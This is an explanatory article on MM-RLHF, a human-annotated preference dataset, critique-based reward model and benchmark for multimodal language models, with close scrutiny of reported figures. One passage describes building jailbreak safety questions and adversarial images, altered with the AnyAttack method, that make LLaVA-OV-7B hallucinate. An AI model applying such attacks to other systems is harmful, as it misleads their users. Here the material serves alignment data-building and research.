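# MM-RLHF: a human-annotated preference dataset, reward model and training method for multimodal language models

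## Collecting the human preferences

MM-RLHF is a project that uses human preferences to train AI models that work with images and video. The project centers on a dataset of about 120,000 comparisons in which a human annotator ranked one answer to a question above another. Yi-Fan Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation led the work during an internship at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, with co-authors at Nanjing University, Peking University, the University of Science and Technology of China, Alibaba and Meta AI. The team released the dataset in February 2025 together with a reward model, a training method and two test sets. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked whether training on human preferences improves these models only in a few areas or nearly everywhere. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) accepted the paper in May, and it appeared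 in the proceedings that July.

A language model writes text by predicting which words are likely to come next, which it learns to do from very large collections of human writing. A multimodal language model also takes images or video as input, so a user can show it a chart or a photograph and ask about it. Learning to predict well does not by itself make a model's answers truthful or safe. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the dominant technique for addressing this problem.

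RLHF starts from preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to the same question and a judgment of which is better. People can often make this judgment even when they couldn't write down the rule behind it. In the classical procedure, engineers first use the pairs to train a reward model, which takes a question and an answer and gives better answers higher scores. The language model then generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) presents direct preference optimization (DPO) as a simplification of this procedure. DPO skips the reinforcement learning and trains the language model directly on the pairs, making the preferred answer in each more probable relative to the rejected one. Despite the project's name, Zhang and colleagues align their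 models with a variant of DPO and use their reward model to decide how much each pair should count.

### The gap in early 2025

Most multimodal models of the time had been trained no further than supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Existing alignment work had narrow goals. Fact-RLHF, which Zhang and colleagues regard as the first multimodal use of RLHF, and LLaVA-Critic, which applied DPO in repeated rounds, belonged to a line of work that made models hallucinate less (describe fewer things that are absent from the picture) or converse better. This work barely improved general ability. Research on video and on questions with several images was done separately, with little of it under a common framework.

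The team mostly blamed the available data. Few human-labeled preference datasets existed, and the team said most of them held fewer than 10,000 samples, too few to cover several kinds of input and many kinds of task. Machine-labeled datasets could be much larger, but their quality was hard to guarantee.

The figure of 10,000 needs a small correction, because one of the three sets the paper cites for it, RLAIF-V, is far bigger and takes its labels from AI feedback. *R1-Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2025), which reports a follow-up project by several of the same researchers, lists 74,802 pairs in RLAIF-V. For human labels, the order of magnitude looks about right. *R1-Reward* lists 10,383 pairs in WildVision-Battle, which records people's preferences between competing models.

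### From ten million samples to thirty thousand questions

The team started with questions from existing datasets. For images, it merged five public sets: VLFeedback, LLaVA-RLHF, LRV-Instruction, UniMM-Chat and the training data of LLaVA-OneVision, an open family of multimodal models. Some of these contain conversations of several turns, which the team split into single exchanges because it is difficult to generate new answers for long dialogues. This produced a pool of over 10 million samples. Video questions came mainly from ShareGPT4Video.

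The main public source of safety questions, VLGuard, has a little over 2,000 harmful samples, so the team added 1,350 of its own. Of these, 850 deal with jailbreaks (attempts to get a model past its safeguards), privacy and discrimination, hacking, violence and self-injury. The other 500 are adversarial images. To make each one, the team paired an ordinary picture with another and used an attack method, AnyAttack, to change each pixel of the first by at most 8 steps on a 255-step scale. The team then checked by hand that the altered pictures caused LLaVA-OV-7B, the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-OneVision, to produce hallucinated descriptions. It also ran most of its experiments on LLaVA-OV-7B, so these attacks were already known to work on the model being trained.

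The pool contained three types of image question. Multiple-choice questions test reasoning and perception with fixed options. The team classed the other questions as "long" if GPT-4o's answer ran over 128 characters and "short" if it ran under. That cut-off is about two lines of print, so the long class includes much more than essays. In the raw pool, 12.17% of questions were long, 83.68% short and 4.14% multiple-choice. A random sample would have been mostly brief answers about simple pictures, so the team resampled towards a 4:5:1 ratio of long, short and multiple-choice questions, which more than tripled the share of long ones.

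To get variety within each type, the team passed every image, and the first frame of every video, through CLIP, a model that turns a picture into a list of numbers such that similar pictures get similar lists. It sorted the results into 100 clusters. (The paper calls the procedure KNN clustering, though a fixed number of cluster centres is characteristic of a different algorithm, k-means.) The team then drew the same number of items at random from each cluster, so that rare kinds of picture, such as medical scans, were as likely to be represented as the everyday photographs that fill such collections. It kept near-identical question texts, since "What is shown here?" is a different question for each picture. The team selected images only by similarity of content, and the dataset ended up with few of very high resolution, a gap that shows in the later results.

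The selection left 29,997 questions: 9,575 long, 12,063 short and 2,125 multiple-choice questions about images, 1,999 on safety and 4,235 about video. It kept roughly one in 420 samples from the image pool.

Several of the strongest models available at the time then answered each question. Qwen2-VL-72B, LLaVA-OV-72B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the image and safety questions, and GPT-4o, LLaVA-Video-72B and Qwen2-VL-72B answered the video questions. All of them are much larger or more capable than the small models the team later trained. The small models therefore learned from comparisons between other models' answers rather than between their own.

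### What the annotators did

More than 50 annotators evaluated the answers over two months. Eight specialists in multimodal research checked samples and sent poor work back. Annotators saw the image or video, the question and the competing answers side by side, and scored each answer on three criteria.

Faithfulness covers whether the objects an answer mentions are in the picture, whether their colour, size and state are right, and whether the relations between them are described correctly. Helpfulness covers whether the answer gives the user relevant information and follows any instructions. The ethical criterion covers safety, privacy, fairness and harm. Each criterion has a five-step scale with a description of every step. For example, "partially inaccurate" means that an answer is mostly correct but has some details wrong. Annotators also wrote a short reason for each score. They then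 ranked all the answers to the question on the three criteria together and gave the basis for the ranking. The ranking supplies the preference pairs. The team used GPT-4o to expand the written reasons into critiques for training its reward model.

Two answers of equal rank yield no preference pair, and such ties also occur where the data would be most useful, on questions so hard that every model fails. The team therefore had annotators write an answer to complete the pair. When all the answers were equally bad, the annotator wrote a correct one, which became the preferred answer against the failures. When the answers were equally good, the annotator made a worse one, by picking a wrong option for a multiple-choice question or adding a false detail to a longer text. The detailed guidelines in the paper's appendix mention only the second procedure, and the paper gives no count of either.

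It would be useful to know how many pairs contain a planted error or a human-written correct answer, because these pairs differ in kind from the rest. A planted error isolates a single fault, which gives a clear training signal, but it may not resemble the mistakes models make on their own. A human-written correct answer differs from the model answers beside it in style as well as accuracy, and a model in training can learn either difference.

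Annotation was slow. A long question took over eight minutes on average according to the paper's main text, and six according to its appendix. The team still used human annotators because it thought models could not do the job. To support this view, the appendix compares human judgments with those of GPT-4o, which received the same ranking criteria. In one example, a geometry problem asks for the length of a side AF but omits a condition needed to work it out. Qwen2-VL and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both attempted a solution, and GPT-4o ranked Qwen2-VL's wrong answer first. The human annotator noticed that the problem has no solution as stated and gave that as the reason for the ranking. Other examples follow the same pattern: options that contradict the question, a picture that does not contain the detail asked about, and a long description with one small error in the middle.

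These cases show that the judge can reward a confident attempt over an honest refusal, which is a real weakness. But the team chose the cases, so they are little evidence of how often the problem arises. For that, the paper cites its experiments, in which GPT-4o is much worse than people at comparing answers. Those experiments treat the human rankings as correct, so every disagreement counts against GPT-4o, even when a second annotator would have agreed with it.

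The February 2025 preprint reports no rate of agreement between annotators and does not describe several people ranking the same answers independently. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* outlines combining several annotators' verdicts as a separate step in RLHF. MM-RLHF instead relied on review by the eight specialists and re-annotation of weak samples. Lack of time was probably not the obstacle to double annotation. Even at eight minutes each, the 29,997 questions would have taken about 4,000 hours, or 80 for each of 50 annotators, which is well under two months of full-time work. Having a second person annotate a few thousand questions would have shown how much of the ranking reflects shared judgement and how much reflects one person's taste. Without that check, "high-quality" describes the careful procedure more than a measured property of the labels.

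The case against machine judges has also weakened. GPT-4o dates from 2024. In May 2025, the R1-Reward paper reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released two weeks after the dataset, agreed with the human ranking on 82% of the pairs in a small test set drawn from the same data.

### Counting the pairs

For each question, the team paired every two answers that differed in rank, whereas many earlier projects had kept only the hardest comparisons. Four answers make at most six pairs, and three answers make at most three. The table compares the maximum number of pairs the models' answers can yield with the numbers Zhang and colleagues later listed in the R1-Reward paper, when they trained on "all instances" of the dataset.

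| Type of question | Questions | Most pairs possible | Pairs listed in R1-Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image, long | 9,575 | 57,450 | 41,163 |
| Image, short | 12,063 | 72,378 | 46,281 |
| Image, multiple-choice | 2,125 | 12,750 | 8,306 |
| Safety | 1,999 | 11,994 | 9,990 |
| Video | 4,235 | 12,705 | no separate entry |
| Total | 29,997 | 167,277 | 105,740 |

The advertised 120,000 pairs average four per question, or about 72% of the maximum, which is plausible. Ties would explain the missing 28%. The listed numbers fit this explanation because short and multiple-choice questions, where several models can easily give the same answer, lose a larger share of their possible pairs than long questions do. Answers written by annotators would raise the total slightly.

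The listed pairs total only 105,740, not the advertised "about 120,000". If the list omits video, video could add at most 12,705 pairs, bringing the total to 118,445, which can fairly be rounded to 120,000. If the long and short entries already include the video pairs, the full dataset is about 12% smaller than advertised. Some evidence supports the second reading, since the paper also sorts video questions into long and short, and the download has folders for long, short, multiple-choice and safety items but none for video.

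The project's README, Kwai-YuanQi's *MM-RLHF* (2025), adds a third set of figures. Its release announcement gives 120,000 samples, but its description of the data gives 20,000 instructions and 80,000 comparison pairs, with three to five answers per instruction. The smaller figures are two thirds of the larger ones, with the same ratio of four comparisons per question, so they may describe an earlier stage of the collection and not have been updated since. The team had more than 80,000 pairs by May 2025, when the R1-Reward paper reported 105,740. Anyone who needs the exact size of the public release can count the pairs in `dpo_pairs.jsonl`. By any of these counts, the dataset is several times larger than the human-labelled sets the team wanted to surpass.

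### Who has trained on the data

The follow-up project R1-Reward was an early user of MM-RLHF. Zhang and colleagues combined the whole dataset with 100,000 pairs from RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision-Battle, for a total of roughly 200,000. They used these to train a reward model that reads two answers together, reasons about them in writing and picks the better one. GPT-4o wrote the example reasoning, with up to three attempts per pair to match the label. For a second stage of training, by reinforcement learning, they used the pairs that GPT-4o needed more than one attempt to match or never matched. They treat these pairs as difficult because the two answers are similar, but some could equally be mislabelled.

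In *BaseReward*, a systematic comparison of ways to build multimodal reward models, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) used the MM-RLHF mixture as their default training data. They later included it in a final set of 2.8 million pairs, where it makes up about 4%. They also trained the same simple reward model, which outputs only a score, on one dataset at a time. On VL-RewardBench, a test set from another group, the model trained on MM-RLHF reached 75.6% accuracy, compared with 73.2% for RLAIF-V and 78.7% for MMPR, which is ten times the size of MM-RLHF. On the test's reasoning questions, MM-RLHF gave 68.6%, compared with 55.4% for RLAIF-V and 60.7% for MMPR, which gives some support to the decision to sample widely across charts, mathematics and documents.

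By contrast, the model trained on the mixture did poorly on safety. It scored 38.2% on the safety and bias portion of Multimodal RewardBench, another outside test, which is worse than chance. Training on RLAIF-V gave 81.7% and training on MMPR gave 97.7%. Nearly 10,000 safety pairs from MM-RLHF did not teach this reward model to judge safety reliably on new questions. The labels cannot be the whole explanation, since the R1-Reward model learned from the same mixture and scored 99.6% on the same portion. In the BaseReward paper, Zhang and colleagues suspect that a model that reasons in words draws on its existing knowledge of safety, while one that only scores must learn about safety from its training pairs.

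Neither project trained on MM-RLHF alone, so their results, good and bad, reflect the whole data mixture. The same holds for *Entropy-Guided Data-Efficient Training for Multimodal Reasoning Reward Models* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a project at Alibaba and Tsinghua University that used MM-RLHF as one of five public sources. This group had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the example reasoning and discarded any pair on which it failed three times to match the label. For MM-RLHF pairs, this meant discarding human judgments that a model failed to reproduce, although the dataset rests on the premise that people see what models miss.

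For the reinforcement learning stage, Yang and colleagues followed R1-Reward in using hard pairs, and measured how uncertain their model was about each of the 17,000. Training on the 2,500 least uncertain pairs gave 71.1% on VL-RewardBench, almost the same as the 71.4% from all 17,000, and ordering those 2,500 from easy to hard raised the score to 77.2%. Training on the 2,500 most uncertain pairs gave 69.0%. The researchers conclude that the data contain both redundancy and noise. GPT-4o had already struggled with all 17,000 pairs, so the finding applies to the least clear part of the mixture, and it does not distinguish wrong labels from hard questions.

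## Training a reward model that writes a critique first

For every answer, the annotators left both a place in a ranking and a written reason for it. Most reward models learn only from the ranking. To build a scalar reward model, engineers take a trained language model, replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small layer that outputs one number, and train the result on preference pairs. Each pair carries a penalty, or loss:

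loss = −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

Here r is the score the model gives an answer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns the gap between the two scores into a probability. If both answers get the same score, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. A gap of 1 in the right direction cuts the loss to 0.313 and a gap of 3 cuts it to 0.049, while a gap of 1 in the wrong direction raises it to 1.313. Training therefore changes the model most on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the gap, adding 10 to every score would leave it unchanged, so scores are meaningful only relative to each other.

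Zhang and colleagues saw two problems with this design. It ignores the annotators' reasons, so training treats a pair decided by a miscounted object the same as a pair decided by a disobeyed instruction. It also gives scores without explanations, so if one answer scores 0.2 below another, a user can't tell whether the lower score reflects a mistake or just a shorter answer. The team thought the obvious alternative, asking an ordinary multimodal model for a ranking in words, relied too much on the model's ability to follow instructions and gave unstable scores.

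### Two heads on one model

The team built MM-RLHF-Reward-7B from LLaVA-OV-7B, keeping the language head, which predicts words, and adding a scoring head, which outputs a number. Given a question, its image or video, and one answer, the language head writes a critique of the answer. The scoring head then computes a score from the question, the answer and the critique. The model processes each answer in a pair separately. The team released the weights, and the model card, MM-RLHF's *The Next Step Forward in Multimodal LLM Alignment* (2025), lists 8.04 billion parameters.

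Each head has its own loss. The language head learns to imitate a reference critique, and its loss at each word grows as the probability it gave that word falls. The scoring head uses the pairwise loss above, except that each score now also depends on a critique. The team added the two losses with equal weight and trained both heads together. As written, the formula sums the critique loss over all the words, so a 100-word critique with a loss of only 0.1 per word would contribute 10, many times the loss on a typical pair. Training code often averages over words instead, which would make the two losses much closer in size.

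During training, the scoring head reads the reference critiques instead of the model's own, a technique called teacher forcing. The model's own critiques are poor early in training, so a scoring head trained on them would learn from noise. But the reference critiques come from the person who ranked the answers, so they nearly always support the correct ranking, and the scoring head has little chance to learn when to discount a critique. After training, the model has to score from critiques it wrote itself, some of which are wrong.

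### Why GPT-4o rewrote the comments

The annotators' comments were accurate but short and often conversational. The team found that these comments made weak training targets for the language head, so it had GPT-4o expand them. The team prompted GPT-4o to make each comment fuller, more professional and more logically rigorous while keeping the strengths and weaknesses the annotator had named. GPT-4o was also instructed not to answer the question itself, to base everything strictly on the human comment, and to avoid speculation or uncertain content. The printed template has slots for the question, the answer and the comment but none for the image, so GPT-4o had little basis for adding its own observations.

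This task is safer for GPT-4o than ranking the answers, which the team thought it did badly. It also makes the later results easier to interpret. If GPT-4o followed the prompt, the longer critiques contain no new judgments, so any benefit must come from their fuller sentences and a style closer to what a language model already writes. The paper does not report checking how often GPT-4o strayed from the comments.

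### The text-only forerunner

Three months before MM-RLHF appeared, *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presented Critic-RM, which trains a reward model for text to write a critique before scoring. It has the same two heads as MM-RLHF's reward model but uses no human-written critiques. Instead, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model writes ten critiques of each answer, each with a mark from 1 to 10. The researchers keep a preference pair only if the preferred answer has the higher average mark. The model then either merges its critiques into a summary or picks the two best, and the results become the training targets.

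Yu and colleagues also varied the weights of the two losses during training, because critique writing improves with repeated passes through the data, while a scoring head tends to overfit after one. They trained only on critiques in the first pass, then shifted weight to scoring during the second until it had 90% of the total. This schedule did better in their tests than constant weights or the reverse order. MM-RLHF used constant weights, and its paper doesn't compare them with a schedule.

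On RewardBench, a text-only test of reward models, a scalar model trained on the same preference data scored 86.4% and the two versions of Critic-RM scored 89.6% and 90.5%. Much of the gain came from safety questions, where the score rose from 83.8% to about 94%. Some of the gain may come from the filtering, since the researchers found that dropping noisy pairs improves scalar models as well. Critiques helped most when labels were scarce. With a tenth of the data, the better version of Critic-RM scored 87.7% and the scalar model scored 81.5%.

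### What the critiques added

Zhang and colleagues used two metrics to measure the effect of critiques on MM-RLHF-RewardBench, a small test set drawn from their own data. ACC is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. ACC+ is the share of questions for which the model gets every pair right. For example, if an annotator ranks four answers A, B, C, D from best to worst and the model scores them 3.1, 2.4, 0.9 and 1.2, only C and D are in the wrong order. The model gets five of the six pairs right, for an ACC of 0.83, but the question counts as a failure for ACC+. On average, random scores would get half the pairs right and put all four answers in the correct order once in 24 tries.

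The team compared a model trained only to score, one that also learned from the raw human comments, and one that learned from the expanded comments. It then tested the reward model again, replacing the model's own critiques with the annotators' comments. The table gives ACC and ACC+ for each.

| Version of the model | Multiple-choice | Long | Short | Safety | Video | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
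| Scoring only | 0.90 / 0.80 | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.60 | 0.69 / 0.33 | 0.70 / 0.60 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| Raw comments | 0.83 / 0.70 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.40 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.80 / 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.57 |
| Expanded comments | 0.93 / 0.70 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.71 / 0.50 | 0.66 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.80 | 0.85 / 0.67 |
| Human comments at test time | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.69 / 0.17 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.93 / 0.87 |

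Each step helped overall, but the gain came from long answers and video. On short answers and safety questions, the model that only scored did better than the one that wrote critiques. With ten questions or fewer of each type, the small differences mean little, but the jump on long answers is hard to attribute to chance. A plausible reason for it is that a long description contains many claims, and a critique can list the false ones. To criticize a one-word answer, the model more or less has to answer the question itself, and if it answers wrong, the scoring head gets a misleading critique.

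The last row shows how much depends on the quality of the critique. With human comments, the same model correctly orders the answers to every long, short and multiple-choice question. The change in scores also shows that the scoring head uses the critiques. But the people who wrote the comments also produced the rankings used as the answer key, and a remark like "wrong option" reveals the verdict. So 0.93 / 0.87 is a ceiling for the scoring head when someone else has already judged the answers. Even with the human comments, the model fully orders the answers to only one safety question in six, so better critiques would not have fixed the problem there.

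The scoring-only row also has two figures that don't add up. The category figures fit a test set of 46 questions, with ten of each type except safety, which has six. With those counts, the scoring-only model got 26 questions fully right, so its ACC+ should be 0.57, but the printed figure is 0.50. The same calculation gives the printed total for all seven other models and variants the team tested. The row's video accuracy of 0.70 can't be right either, because the other video figures all fit 25 pairs, and 70% of 25 is 17.5.

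A misprint in the video figures could explain both faults, since a video ACC+ of 0.30 would give exactly 0.50 overall. If so, the paper's headline gain of 17 points from critiques stands. If the overall figure is the misprint, the gain is only about 10 points, and the raw human comments added nothing to ACC+. These figures come from the February 2025 preprint and should be checked against the ICML version before either reading is accepted.

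The team also tried having the model write several critiques of each answer and averaging the scores. Performance fell, which the team attributed to occasional inaccurate critiques. Yu and colleagues found that averaging over 32 critiques helped, mostly on reasoning and safety, but the gain of 0.5 to 0.9 points on RewardBench was small for 32 times as many critiques. Their model was ten times the size, so inaccurate critiques may have affected its scores less.

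### A controlled comparison goes the other way

BaseReward, a September 2025 paper by Zhang and colleagues with the same lead author as MM-RLHF, reports a less favorable result. It compares different types of reward model, all trained from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the R1-Reward data mixture. GPT-4o wrote the critiques and the example reasoning. Some of the models compared are generative, meaning they state in text which of two answers is better. Some of these output only "1" or "2", while R1-Reward writes out its reasoning first. The figures are percentages of correct verdicts, averaged over the categories of each test.

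| Type of reward model | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Safety part of Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar | 75.6 | 64.5 | 42.9 |
| Critique-based | 62.8 | 63.9 | 78.5 |
| Generative, verdict only, untrained | 53.1 | 64.4 | 77.6 |
| Generative, verdict only, trained | 73.1 | 69.3 | 75.3 |
| R1-Reward before reinforcement learning | 64.1 | 72.5 | 95.7 |
| R1-Reward | 71.4 | 82.2 | 99.6 |

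On VL-RewardBench the scalar model beat the critique-based one by almost 13 points, with a lead in all three categories. The near tie on Multimodal RewardBench depends entirely on safety. Over the other six categories the scalar model averages 68.1% and the critique-based model 61.4%. (The paper also prints a combined score of 60.4 for the critique-based model. The mean of its two test averages is 63.4, and for the other models the combined score does match that mean.)

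The critiques may contribute little to the critique-based model's lead on safety. The untrained generative model scored almost as well there by outputting a single digit without reasoning. This fits the researchers' suspicion that models that generate text draw on safety knowledge they already have.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to the quality of the critiques. They argue that a poorly trained critic becomes a bottleneck, and that the original MM-RLHF model did slightly better than their new version because it learned from human comments, which are hard to collect at scale. The MM-RLHF ablation supports the first claim, since swapping in human comments at test time raised ACC+ from 0.67 to 0.87. The second claim has weaker support. The original model scored only about 50% on VL-RewardBench, well below the new version's 62.8%, though the original was built on an older base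 model. Testing the explanation would require training the same base model once on human critiques and once on GPT-4o's, and the BaseReward comparison has no such pair of runs.

The R1-Reward rows suggest another cause. Before reinforcement learning, R1-Reward had only learned to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning, and it scored 64.1% on VL-RewardBench, close to the critique-based model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, added more than seven points. The critique-based model's language head isn't trained on whether verdicts are correct. Its loss rewards similarity to the reference text, and a critique can match nearly every word of that text but still get the decisive detail wrong.

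The scalar model also improved when the researchers in the same paper replaced its single-layer scoring head with a two-layer one and a better activation function (the nonlinear step between layers). Its ACC / ACC+ on MM-RLHF-RewardBench rose from 0.87 / 0.71 to 0.93 / 0.80, about as large a gain as the original project got from expanded critiques. Heads with three or more layers did worse. It isn't clear which head the scalar model had in the comparison of reward model types, but even the single-layer version averaged 70.3% on VL-RewardBench, well ahead of the critique-based model. The researchers built the rest of their project on scalar models, which also take less compute to run because they don't write a critique.

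### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

These tests measure only whether the model prefers the right answer. *MM-Critic* (2025), which introduces a test of critiques by multimodal models, notes that VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench mainly treat judging as a choice between two answers. MM-RLHF-RewardBench likewise checks whether the scores put the answers in the right order. One of the MM-RLHF team's two reasons for adding critiques was to let people see why an answer got its score, and a critique that is wrong about the picture fails to do that even when the score is right.

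Later work on text models suggests that this happens often. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counted how often generative reward models that compare two answers gave a correct verdict with a flawed critique. The share was 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for one specialized 7-billion-parameter model. The mismatch was rare on mathematics problems, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right number, whereas guessing picks the better of two answers half the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro decided which critiques were flawed by comparing them with human ones, so a sound critique that raised different points could have counted as flawed, and the true shares may be lower.

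Their remedy uses human critiques to set rewards during reinforcement learning, rather than as text for the model to copy, as in MM-RLHF. The model gets a reward for a correct verdict and a bonus if its critique also makes the same main points as the human one. It gets nothing for a wrong verdict, whatever the critique. For examples without a human critique, a helper model predicts the bonus. A 7-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4% over seven tests with the bonus and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the average with the bonus, but the seven scores don't average to that.) The improvement in verdicts is small, but the critiques improved more clearly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro revised answers to programming problems using only the model's critiques, 87% of the results were correct, compared with 82% using critiques from a model trained without the bonus.

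Wang and colleagues also found that scalar models beat generative ones at 7 to 8 billion parameters. Generative models improved a lot between 7 and 32 billion, while scalar models gained little even at 70 billion. The models came from different teams with different training data, so the comparison is loose. Still, it fits the other results in this section, where critiques helped Critic-RM at 70 billion parameters and hurt on balance in BaseReward's comparison at 7 billion. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B may be too small to write a reliable critique before it scores.

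*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the objection that human critiques are hard to scale by using them for only 12,000 of its 60,000 text-only training pairs. A helper model learns from these critiques to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. It then checks each new critique against its list and marks every point as covered correctly, missing or misstated, with a larger penalty for misstatements than for omissions. When all of the reward model's attempts at a pair reach the wrong verdict, it tries again with a list of the points it missed, but without the right answer. The helper is used only during training. Li and colleagues report gains over training on verdicts alone on all seven of their tests.

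Both methods need human critiques to start from, which MM-RLHF has. The BaseReward comparison used GPT-4o's critiques instead, so it remains unknown how well a multimodal reward model would do if trained this way on MM-RLHF's human critiques.

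## Testing reward models on MM-RLHF-RewardBench

Zhang and colleagues wanted to use their reward model to guide the training of other models, so they needed to know how reliable its scores were. To build MM-RLHF-RewardBench, they randomly selected ten questions from each category of their dataset, which gave 170 pairs of answers.

To test a model that scores one answer at a time, the user scores every answer and checks whether the scores follow the human ranking. A judge that reads two answers together often favors an answer for its position. If the preferred answer always came first, a judge that always picked the first answer would score 100%. The user should shuffle the order, or ask twice and reverse the order the second time. ACC is the share of pairs ordered correctly, and ACC+ is the share of questions for which every pair is ordered correctly.

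### How small the test is

The size of each category can be inferred from published percentages. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores in the BaseReward paper are consistent with 28 of 42 pairs correct on multiple-choice questions (66.67%), 34 of 37 on long answers (91.89%), 31 of 34 on short answers (91.18%), 28 of 32 on safety (87.50%) and 19 of 25 on video (76.00%). Together these make 140 of 170, or 82.35%, matching the paper's overall score. The model's ACC+ of 65.22% corresponds to 30 of the 46 questions, six of which are on safety.

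Each of the 46 questions therefore counts for 2.2 points of ACC+. The standard error of a share p measured on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). For an ACC+ of 0.67 on 46 questions, it is about 7 points, so the 95% range runs from roughly 54% to 81%. For an ACC of 0.85, the standard error would be 2.7 points if the 170 pairs were independent, and 5.3 points if all the pairs from a question were right or wrong together. The true figure lies between the two, because pairs from the same question share answers, and one badly misjudged answer can put three pairs in the wrong order.

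Comparing two models' results question by question on the same test can detect smaller differences than these errors suggest. This requires each model's verdict on every question, but the published tables give only totals.

### Scores since February 2025

MM-RLHF-Reward-7B led the first table, with 85% ACC and 67% ACC+. The table did not include IXC-2.5-Reward, a scalar model from January 2025, and a reader asked the team to add it as a baseline. In the follow-up papers, it scored 71% ACC and 50% ACC+.

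Three papers report results on the benchmark. *Rationale Matters* (2026) presents Proxy-GRM, which writes a critique before giving its verdict. *Learning What Matters*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), presents VL-MDR, which picks the three most relevant of 21 criteria for each question, scores the answer on each and combines the scores. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train a scalar model on 929,000 pairs and also test GPT-5.2 as a judge. The table converts each percentage back into numbers of pairs and questions.

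| Model | Published | ACC / ACC+ (%) | Pairs right, of 170 | Questions right, of 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B | February 2025 | 85 / 67 | 144 | 31 |
| MM-RLHF-Reward-7B, later figure | September 2025 | 82 / 63 | 140 | 29 |
| GPT-4o | February 2025 | 74 / 50 | 126 | 23 |
| GPT-4o, later figure | May 2025 | 58 / 26 | 99 | 12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | May 2025 | 82 / 65 | 140 | 30 |
| R1-Reward | May 2025 | 81 / 54 | 137 | 25 |
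| IXC-2.5-Reward | September 2025 | 71 / 50 | 121 | 23 |
| BaseReward | September 2025 | 92 / 80 | 156 | 37 |
| Proxy-GRM | March 2026 | 83 / 63 | 141 | 29 |
| VL-MDR | April 2026 | 85 / 70 | 145 | 32 |
| DT2IT-MRM on Qwen2.5-VL | April 2026 | 91 / 78 | 155 | 36 |
| DT2IT-MRM on Qwen3-VL | April 2026 | 89 / 72 | 152 | 33 |
| GPT-5.2 | April 2026 | 68 / 41 | 116 | 19 |

Many of the differences are tiny in these units. VL-MDR beats the original MM-RLHF-Reward-7B result by one pair and one question, although Chen and colleagues describe "clear advantages" for it on the strict metric. The better version of DT2IT-MRM trails BaseReward by the same amount. BaseReward's lead over MM-RLHF-Reward-7B is larger, at six or eight questions depending on which figure one uses, but even that is less than two standard errors if one treats the two results as independent.

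### One model, several scores

GPT-4o got 27 fewer pairs and 11 fewer questions right in May 2025 than in February. On video, its correct pairs fell from 20 to 10. The later tables include no explanation for the change. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B got only four fewer pairs right, so its lead over GPT-4o grew from 11 points of ACC to 24.

A change in the prompt or the procedure could have that effect, since other judges' scores also vary widely between papers. LLaVA-Critic, an open model for judging multimodal answers, first got 45% ACC when scoring answers one at a time and 35% when comparing them. Chen and colleagues list it at 54%, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues measured 74%. These gaps are larger than most gaps between competing models, and sampling error can't explain them because the questions are the same.

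R1-Reward has the most serious discrepancy. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues retested the released model and got 48% ACC and 22% ACC+, down from 81% and 54% in the original evaluation. They report that the original evaluation always put the preferred answer first, which would raise the score of any model that favours the first answer. They also found that the model often fell into repetitive loops, so the code could not extract a verdict. These failures may help explain why it scored below chance, and a setup that handled them better might give a higher score.

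R1-Reward's developers had balanced the order of answers in its training data, which should have discouraged it from preferring one position. But the BaseReward paper, by some of the same researchers, describes the model as highly sensitive to the prompt and to the order of the answers. Its score on Multimodal RewardBench also fell in the retest, from 82% to 53%, and its safety score there fell from 99.6% to 80.9%. R1-Reward's strong results in BaseReward's comparison of model types are therefore in doubt.

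### What a high score shows

The training and test questions come from the same dataset, with answers from the same few models and rankings from the same annotators. A reward model trained on MM-RLHF can therefore do well on the benchmark by learning patterns specific to this data. In the R1-Reward paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that the similarity between the training and test data limits how well MM-RLHF-Reward-7B generalizes.

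Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made the clearest measurement by training scalar models on equal amounts of different data. The table gives the models' accuracy on all three tests.

| Training data | MM-RLHF-RewardBench (ACC) | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 pairs from MM-RLHF | 94.7 | 51.2 | 75.7 |
| 50,000 pairs from their own pipeline | 77.1 | 75.9 | 78.0 |

The model trained on MM-RLHF got 161 of the 170 pairs right, five more than BaseReward did after training on 2.8 million pairs. On VL-RewardBench it was barely better than chance. MM-RLHF-Reward-7B scores about the same there with an older base model and a critique step, which suggests that the data limits performance on that test more than the design does. The data transferred much better to Multimodal RewardBench.

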